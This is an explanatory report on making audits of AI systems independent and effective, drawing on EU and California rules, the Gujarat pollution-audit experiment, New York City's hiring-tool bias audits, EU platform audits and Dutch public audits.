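California already requires some businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits, under rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. The rules cover businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also cover businesses with annual revenue above $25 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. A large supplier of hiring tools could fall into the second group.

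According to Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026), the audit must assess whichever of eighteen listed components the auditor considers applicable. These include access controls, logs, penetration tests, oversight of suppliers and incident response, so they overlap with much of the audit described above. The auditor must report weaknesses and the company's plan and timetable for correcting them. *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Elser, adds that auditors must base their findings on specific evidence and not mainly on managers' assertions.

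None of the eighteen components is specific to AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the rules as no longer necessary. The audits concern the protection of personal information, for example against unauthorised access or changes. A company could pass even if applicants could easily manipulate its tool by rewriting their own CVs, because doing so does not give them access to anyone's data.

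After public comment, the agency also dropped proposed requirements to report the audit to the company's board and to document the resources set aside for fixing weaknesses. An employee may carry out the audit if the company can show that the employee is independent. The report goes to an executive responsible for cybersecurity, and the rules do not expressly require the company to send it to the agency. Instead, an executive certifies to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor's decisions.

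Businesses with revenue above $100 million must submit their first certification by 1 April 2028, for an audit covering 2027. Those with revenue of $50 million to $100 million have until April 2029, and smaller ones until April 2030.

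## How can auditors be kept independent of the companies they audit?

The best-tested way to keep auditors independent is to stop the audited company from choosing and paying them, and to have someone else recheck part of their work. Most current rules require neither. They forbid certain conflicts of interest, such as auditors selling advice to the companies they audit, but still let the company choose and pay its auditor.

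Four sets of rules are relevant to auditor independence. Article 31 of the AI Act covers notified bodies. ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for organisations that certify products. ISO/IEC 42006 covers organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. It builds on an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains most of the detail on impartiality. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. None of these rules binds a private auditor of the hospital's ranking tool unless the auditor has agreed to follow it.

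### Payment and choice of auditor

An auditor who displeases a client may lose next year's work. Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Accepting the provider's fee evidently does not breach this rule, since the Act leaves providers to pay for their own assessments. The EU's 2008 template for product laws prohibits linking the pay of assessors or senior managers to the number of assessments or their results. Article 31 omits this prohibition, but a body that paid its staff a bonus for each certificate would be unlikely to meet the general requirement of impartiality.

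Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier must not let financial pressure compromise its impartiality, and must keep checking for risks to it. The person who decides on the certificate must not have taken part in the evaluation. Certifiers of management systems have similar duties. The Digital Services Act prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result.

These rules deal with crude pressure, but an auditor on a flat fee can still hope to be rehired. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor of advanced AI may also fear losing access to the company's next model. They recommend that no single client provide a material share of an audit firm's revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this may be too strict for an industry with so few clients.

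Letting companies choose their auditors also threatens independence, because auditors known for leniency gain business. The maker of the hospital's entrance cameras cannot lodge the same application with two notified bodies, but the procedure does not stop it from asking several how they interpret the rules before it applies. Under Article 33, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, a notified body needs the provider's agreement before it uses a subcontractor. This helps protect trade secrets, but it lets the company turn down a specialist known for finding faults. The Digital Services Act also lets platforms choose their auditors, and the ISO standards regulate certifiers rather than their clients.

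### Consulting and staff who change sides

An auditor who has advised a company may later have to judge the results of that advice. Article 31 bars notified bodies, their senior managers and their assessors from direct involvement in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems, although they may use an assessed system that they need for their own operations. They must also avoid any activity that could compromise their judgement, especially consultancy. The ISO standards also prohibit certifiers from offering their clients consultancy on what they certify.

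The Digital Services Act is more permissive. An auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the twelve months after it. Because the restriction covers only related services, a firm could audit how a platform recommends videos while earning far more from the same platform for tax advice, unless the authorities treated that income itself as a conflict of interest.

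People can also bring a conflict of interest with them when they change jobs. Article 31 is written in the present tense and sets no waiting period, so an engineer could leave the camera company in May and join a notified body in June. The general duty of impartiality should keep her from working on her old employer's application, but the Act does not specify for how long. ISO/IEC 17065 lets the certifier decide how long staff must wait before reviewing a product they advised on, and mentions two years as common. ISO/IEC 17021-1 suggests at least two years.

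None of these rules requires assessors to wait before joining a company they have just assessed. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, because the prospect of a well-paid job may influence assessors more than the fees their employers receive.

### Familiarity and borrowed evidence

An auditor who returns every year gets to know the system, but may also come to trust the people who run it and repeat the same checks. The Digital Services Act limits an audit firm to ten consecutive years with the same platform. EU medical devices law generally limits an individual lead auditor to three consecutive years with the same manufacturer. Article 31 and the two ISO standards set no fixed limit, so a company audited under them could keep the same lead auditor indefinitely.

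An auditor with no financial or personal tie to a company may still depend on the company's evidence. If the auditor of the ranking tool uses the company's test CVs, test software and logs, the audit may repeat the company's mistakes. The AI Act gives notified bodies the power to run their own tests, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give auditors access to data and premises without trying to influence them. But none of the four sets of rules requires an auditor's tools to differ from the company's.

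This gap matters more as auditors begin to use AI themselves. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out that ISO/IEC 42006 covers impartiality but not shared AI models or protecting evidence from tampering. They also cite a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the country's six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

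### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a private audit every year. The plant hired the auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme already required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports.

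Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator during 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

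- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
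- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the plants still audited under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. The auditors had apparently chosen figures that would satisfy the law without attracting attention, and some probably never took the measurements.

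The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particles, while the colleges found 14% in that range. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore cannot be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

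About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants from both groups. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants had discharged less into the water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the 2.7-percentage-point rise in the share of readings within the legal limit. The average difference depended partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halved the effect, though Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

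The plants had reason to respond because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. It kept the harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which may explain why those plants improved most. If the regulator had ignored the reports, making them accurate would probably have changed much less.

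The researchers introduced the new rules as a package because there were too few plants to test each part separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution had been falling under the new rules, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else might have changed at the same time. The evidence for rechecks is weaker. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their plants. The study does not isolate the effects of random assignment or central payment.

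Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks, random assignment and higher fees depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the figures. Even with rechecks, auditors who were not randomly assigned would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. And if an assigned auditor's fee did not cover the cost of measurement, the auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements.

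Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network whose members conducted the study, confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment. Two years is too short to show whether auditors and plants would eventually find ways around the rules.

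The results apply only partly to AI. Auditors can measure the same pollutant in the same way, but when they audit a ranking tool they may disagree about which nurses are qualified or which groups to compare. Rechecking is easier for software, however, because a stored copy of the ranking tool can process the same CVs under the same conditions a year later. The engineering colleges had to return quickly because emissions vary from day to day. Rechecks therefore suit the accuracy, fairness and security tests better than judgements about whether a remaining risk is acceptable.

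### Supply-chain auditors

A study of factory inspections helps separate the effect of payment on auditors from the effect of familiarity. International brands commonly hire auditors to check whether suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

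The average factory audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. The analysis compared audits of the same factory and accounted for how many it had already had, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the second result. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, which suggests that payment may matter even when the audited company has limited control over the process.

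These differences are much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, and the evidence is weaker. Nobody assigned payment or auditors at random, so a brand might, for example, have paid for the audit itself when it suspected a problem, although Short and colleagues' interviews gave no sign of this. Nobody rechecked the factories either, so the data show how many violations auditors reported but not how many they missed.

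Teams with better training also reported more violations, about one more on average when their most trained member had taken seven more courses. An independent auditor who doesn't know what to look for may therefore find less than a well-trained one with a slight conflict of interest. For the ranking tool, this is a reason to ask about the auditor's experience with hiring systems as well as its sources of income.

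### The PIP breast implants

An auditor can also miss serious wrongdoing by doing only what the procedure requires. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material.

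TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times from 1998 onwards and announced every visit in advance. It never had the implants tested or examined PIP's business records, which might have revealed the purchases of industrial silicone. PIP had hidden the material from the inspectors. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

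In February 2017 the Court ruled that the medical devices law of the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determined whether an injured patient could claim compensation from one. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

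The case shows the danger of letting the audited company decide what the auditor sees. It isn't direct evidence that the fee corrupted TÜV Rheinland's judgement, because nobody has shown that it overlooked the fraud to keep a client. But a body that depends on clients has little commercial reason to do more than the law demands. EU lawmakers responded with a new medical devices law that requires sample tests and unannounced audits at least once every five years.

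The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies does not mention unannounced visits. A camera maker warned of a visit could hide complaints or prepare a special version of its software for it. The Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the state is liable for them, but a visitor misidentified by a hospital's cameras would still need a national law that allows a claim against the notified body.

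### Assignment and pooled fees

For biometric systems, the notifying authority could copy the Gujarat arrangement by drawing a notified body at random from those designated for that kind of system. The AI Act already lets the Commission assign the notified body for systems that the AI Office supervises, though the provider still pays that body. If a national authority collected the fees and paid the bodies itself, providers would no longer pay their auditors directly.

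Setting the fee would be harder than in Gujarat, where most plants were similar textile factories. A face-recognition system trained on millions of images takes longer to assess than a small tool that sorts people by age. The authority could set several fee bands and let a body ask for more time if it found something unexpected. If the fee were too low, bodies would have a reason to skip tests, just as the Gujarat auditors had a reason to skip measurements.

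Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. They do not choose among these options, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat study, but they want the industry to make progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately, but only the risk of losses they would have to cover. A nurse who never learns why the ranking tool rejected her is unlikely to make a claim, so an insurer might care little about that error.

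Having customers appoint the auditor seems more promising for hiring tools, which have no compulsory outside assessment. Several hospitals, for example, could share the cost of an auditor and require the software company to cooperate as a condition of purchase. Short and colleagues' results give this arrangement some support. But a hospital's interests differ from its job applicants', and a hospital that has spent a year installing a tool might not want to hear that the tool is unfair. The hospitals should therefore appoint the auditor before they sign the contract.

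A smaller reform is to pay the auditor in advance. Duflo and colleagues mention that New York's attorney general reached such an agreement with credit rating agencies in 2008. Advance payment prevents a company from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the company can still hire a different auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, which would prevent companies from shopping for the auditor that asks for the least access.

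### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation is easier than changing who pays, but the evidence for it is modest. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms did not stop widespread falsification, presumably because the next firm also wanted to please the plant. The 4% difference in the supply-chain study concerns individual auditors rather than firms. Short and colleagues conclude that brands should have audit companies rotate their staff, which brings in a new auditor while keeping some knowledge of the factory within the audit company.

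One reasonable rule for the entrance cameras would be to copy the three-year limit on lead auditors from medical devices law. Changing the whole notified body would be more disruptive, because the new one would have to learn how the system works, but it could still be worth doing occasionally. California requires companies that report greenhouse gas emissions to change their verification firm every six years, according to Short and colleagues.

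Cooling-off periods address a different problem, and none of these studies measured their effect. They are easy to justify for the person who leads an audit or decides on a certificate. A two-year ban on every former employee would be harder to justify in a field with few experts, because someone who helped build a system often knows best where its faults are likely to be.

### Oversight bodies and public auditors

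Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit organisation with government-backed powers. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards for auditors of advanced AI, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation after serious violations. They want it to have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep it from serving the industry it oversees.

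In the EU, a notifying authority supervises notified bodies and can demand all relevant documents, including the provider's, but a private auditor of a hiring tool may have no such supervisor.

Gujarat's experience suggests that the power to strike off auditors achieves little unless someone repeats their work. The regulator had that power under the old rules, but considered the audits so unreliable that it reviewed most of them only as a formality. An oversight body should therefore choose some audits at random and have another auditor repeat the main tests with the same access. Rechecking even a small share of audits can deter repeated dishonesty. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck.

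Governments could also do the audits themselves, as the AI Act already provides for biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities. A public auditor has no client to lose, but it may face political pressure to approve a system that a ministry has already spent a large sum on. Public inspectors are also not always effective, and Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Public auditors need to be independent of the ministry that buys the system, and someone should recheck their work too.

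### Cost, expertise and delay

Companies can object that independent audits cost more. In Gujarat the fixed fee was nearly double the usual price, before the cost of rechecks. But the usual price was low because many auditors were not doing the work, so plants had been paying for reports of little value. The objection is stronger for a small software company, for which even an honest audit may be a large expense. Article 34 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to take a provider's size into account without lowering the level of protection. A levy based on revenue could also spread the cost, though larger companies would then help pay for their competitors' audits.

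The shortage of experts is a harder problem. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of the most advanced models had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. The proposed compromise would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but allow other team members to do so if they disclose it. Someone who has recently left the company could do a narrow technical task under an independent lead auditor. University researchers could fill some remaining gaps after extra training.

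Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more audits and in workable rules about who may do them. The exceptions are also easier to defend for the most advanced models than for hiring tools. An auditor of the ranking tool mainly needs staff who understand statistics, software testing and recruitment, and should be able to find such people who have never worked for the seller.

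Independence rules could also delay new products, because a company that cannot choose its notified body cannot pick the one with the shortest queue. Choosing the body at random would also add little protection if only two bodies could assess emotion recognition. Brundage and colleagues warn that small companies may abandon products if they cannot manage even a basic audit, and that demanding more audits than auditors can do well encourages poor work.

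The Gujarat researchers dealt with the queue by assigning plants to each audit firm in proportion to its capacity. In both years, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because the fixed fee was higher than the usual one. An EU authority could assign work in the same way and set a deadline for each assessment. Where there are too few assessment bodies for random assignment to be meaningful, the authority could start by rechecking a random sample of assessments and publishing how much of each body's income comes from its largest clients.

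### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, from September 2026, grades three kinds of auditor independence from 0 to 3, whereas rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. The three kinds concern who controls and pays the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Party | Model and tools | Evidence |
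|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review their own work | Same model, version and tools | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version, but some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes are detectable |
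| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays | No shared component that learned from data | Records from a protected environment that proves which code produced them |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit would get 0 if the auditor used the company's own model and relied on the system's account of itself, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. The second grade cannot exceed 1 if the company refuses to disclose which models its system uses. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the final opinion.

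Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the protocol mainly for AI agents that act with little supervision, and consider a conventional audit sufficient for a system that only scores applications for a human. Their second kind of independence still matters for the ranking tool if the auditor uses AI. Suppose the auditor asks a language model to judge which nurses are qualified, and the ranking tool is built on the same model. Both may misread a foreign diploma in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation. An experienced recruiter who read the CVs would be a better check.

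Using several similar models does not solve the problem. If *n* reviewers make errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth about as much as this number of independent reviewers:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to 1.8 independent reviewers, and adding more can't raise that number above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, although those judges were rating text, not auditing a system.

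They also modelled how often different audits would find and report faults that an AI agent had missed in its own work. In their calculations, an internal team that used the same family of model and the provider's logs caught 5.9% of faults in two of the four categories and none in the other two. An outside firm with different tools and well-protected evidence caught at least 77% in every category. None of these figures was measured in real audits. The 5.9% figure assumes that the internal team's model shares 90% of its misses with the agent's model and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible assumptions gave results between 2.0% and 15.7%.

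A single overall grade can also mislead. In the same model, an internal team with different tools and well-protected records had an overall grade of 1, yet caught more faults in its worst category than an audit graded 2 on everything (52% against 46%). Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades. Auditors must also state what each important record covers, because a log can be fully protected against tampering and still omit half the applicants.

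The protocol seems too generous in giving notified bodies grade 3, its top grade for party. It defines that grade as requiring a third party to appoint and pay the auditor. The maker of the hospital's entrance cameras would normally choose its notified body and pay it directly, which fits grade 2. The body would reach grade 3 only if someone else, such as a public authority, chose and paid it.

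## Have audits of AI systems led to changes?

Audits have led to some changes in AI systems, but the best-documented case was a voluntary audit in which researchers tested companies' systems and publicly named the companies. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools and the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms have produced many reports but much less evidence of improvement. Public bodies such as the Netherlands Court of Audit have found serious faults in government systems, though it is often unclear whether anyone corrected them.

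### New York City's bias audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may use an automated tool in hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. If the hospital were in New York City, it would have to arrange the audit itself, because the city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere.

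The audit consists mainly of a few calculations. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it scores candidates, as the ranking tool does, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

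Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selected Black applicants half as often as white applicants could keep using it under this law if the employer published the figures, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law doesn't require auditors to consider age or disability, or to check whether high-scoring applicants do the job well. The median is also a poor guide to the hospital's tool. If 1,000 people applied for a post, 500 would score above the median, but the recruiters would read about thirty names. Gaps between groups often widen towards the top of a ranking, and this audit doesn't measure them there.

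The rules leave much to the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect, or how to interpret it.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's 2023 rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

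Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. For example, two New York hospitals could buy the same ranking tool, but only one would need an audit because it gives the score more weight than anything else. The other says that its recruiters give equal weight to the score and their own reading of the CV, so it doesn't need one. An applicant can't see how either hospital weighs the score.

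*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search for published audits by 155 students at Cornell University. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

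The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Some may have been waiting for an auditor, or have published a report that the students didn't find. Others may have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that publish an audit but cannot tell how many others should have done so.

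Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. These limits don't affect the main point, because even a perfect search of every employer's website could not establish which employers needed an audit.

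### Reasons not to publish

An employer may have good commercial reasons to keep an unfavourable audit private. The city can fine it up to $1,500 per violation per day for doing so, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 would give an applicant's lawyers useful evidence.

The published results are consistent with this incentive. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the Cornell team analysed were below 0.8. But auditors of hiring tools interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Before the Cornell study began, one employer had removed a report containing ratios below 0.8. It may have stopped using the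 tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

At least one employer changed its hiring practices because of the law. It told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants benefited is uncertain. No law requires employers to publish figures on bias among human recruiters, so the applicants may have faced a process whose bias nobody had measured.

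### The quality of the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours on the search because the city keeps no central list, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell study's much lower figure, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit that reports twenty ratios needs only one low result to be included in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex combined.

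Missing data make many of the favourable results unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each group. If the auditor knows of *a* applicants in a group, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate must be between these limits:

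*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

For example, suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Asian, no group had a higher selection rate, and another 100 applicants did not state their race. The published impact ratio for Asian applicants would be 1. But if the 100 applicants who did not state their race were all Asian and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Asian applicants would be 25% and the ratio 0.5.

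By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The method deliberately makes an extreme assumption, that everyone with missing data belongs to one group, which is unlikely. If they were distributed like the applicants whose group was known, the figure would fall to 28%. Under either assumption, an auditor should not declare that a tool has "passed" when most applicants' data are missing, as one auditor did.

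Some audits revealed even less. When an employer has too little data from real use, the law allows the auditor to use test data, and about one in six reports relied on it. One auditor generated random scores for fictitious applicants, which could not show how the tool treated anyone. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell how much came from the employer that published the report. The hospital could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

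These weaknesses also make it hard to tell whether tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, and many reports did not identify the tool's version. Even when the ratio changed between years, the cause could have been a better model, different applicants or a different choice of data.

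Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring technology. The team has published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. The review also found that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

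The agency mostly waited for complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. Few applicants would know enough to complain anyway, because they would have to discover that the employer used a tool and gave the tool enough weight for the law to apply.

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints properly, train staff and write clearer procedures. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This last change could matter most, because an inspector who watches recruiters use a tool has a much better chance of judging whether the law covers it.

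According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. More inspections would probably produce more published audits, but the audits in their 2023–2024 form would not have shown whether the tools treat applicants better.

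### The EU's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act leaves much less doubt about who needs an audit, because the European Commission names the platforms and search engines that must have one every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks of its service and explaining how it recommends content.

According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable for them.

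*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the company must then take the measures necessary to implement the auditor's recommendations. Article 37 of the Act gives it one month to write an implementation report. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify this and describe any other steps it has taken to correct the breach. It must also publish both the audit report and its response, so the public can see when it has rejected its auditor's advice. Local Law 144 has no comparable procedure.

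The first major reports, including EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok, appeared in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how the auditors in this first round checked compliance with three of the Act's provisions on algorithmic systems, and argues for testing the algorithms themselves.

The ban on using profiling to target advertisements at minors shows why such tests could help. An auditor could read the company's policy, interview engineers and inspect the settings meant to block these advertisements. Or the auditor could create accounts for several fictitious 15-year-olds, give each a different interest, and record the advertisements that appear. If the account used to watch football videos consistently received more football advertisements than the others, the auditor would have reason to investigate, regardless of the policy.

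Sampling is another difficulty. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines it, along with the role of legal analysis of content. If an auditor randomly selects 400 of a platform's decisions to remove posts, and lawyers judge 5% of them to be wrong, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is between roughly 3% and 7%. This calculation would not be valid if the company had chosen the 400 decisions. Even a random sample of removed posts would provide no information about illegal posts that the platform had left online.

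The auditors have a reasonable defence. The Act requires them to give an opinion on legal compliance, and they can check some duties, such as explaining to users how recommendations work, largely from documents and the app itself. In the first round, they also had no previous audits to use as benchmarks. The defence is weaker for duties that depend on how an algorithm behaves, because a document can describe a safeguard that doesn't work.

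Auditors' opinions alone are weak evidence of improvement. If an opinion on one of a platform's duties changes from "negative" to "positive" the next year, the auditor now considers the platform compliant with that duty, but the reason could be a new safeguard, a better written policy or a more lenient auditor. The public sees only the non-confidential version of the report, which may omit the evidence needed to identify the reason.

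The Commission can act without an audit. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included the deceptive design of its blue verification badge. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, before the first round of audit reports, so the audits cannot have prompted it. Audits may still help investigators, for example by showing that a company knew about a fault and chose not to correct it.

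### Public auditors in the Netherlands and New York

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent public body that examines government spending and policy. It doesn't depend on fees from the agencies it audits and can choose which of their systems to examine. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported that the more complex automated systems needed better scrutiny and quality control than ministries were giving them. The court developed basic requirements for this purpose because the government had none.

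The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements, choosing them by analysing risks across many government organisations. Some supported simple tasks, such as sending traffic fines to the right address, while others partly automated decisions, for instance on housing benefit. Six of the nine failed, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). One of the six was a system that the police used to predict where and when incidents were likely, and which they did not check for bias.

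This audit covered more than Local Law 144 requires. Besides the model and data, the court examined who was responsible for each system, how the agency protected privacy, and who could access the system. An audit of impact ratios would not have revealed that an agency had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for it.

The Social Insurance Bank, the agency that runs Dutch social insurance, stopped using one of the nine, an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. The court warned that, as a result, civil servants would have to do more work by hand and would receive fewer warnings of possible misuse. The bank had withdrawn the algorithm by the time the court published its findings, so publicity cannot have been the cause, though the audit may have influenced the decision.

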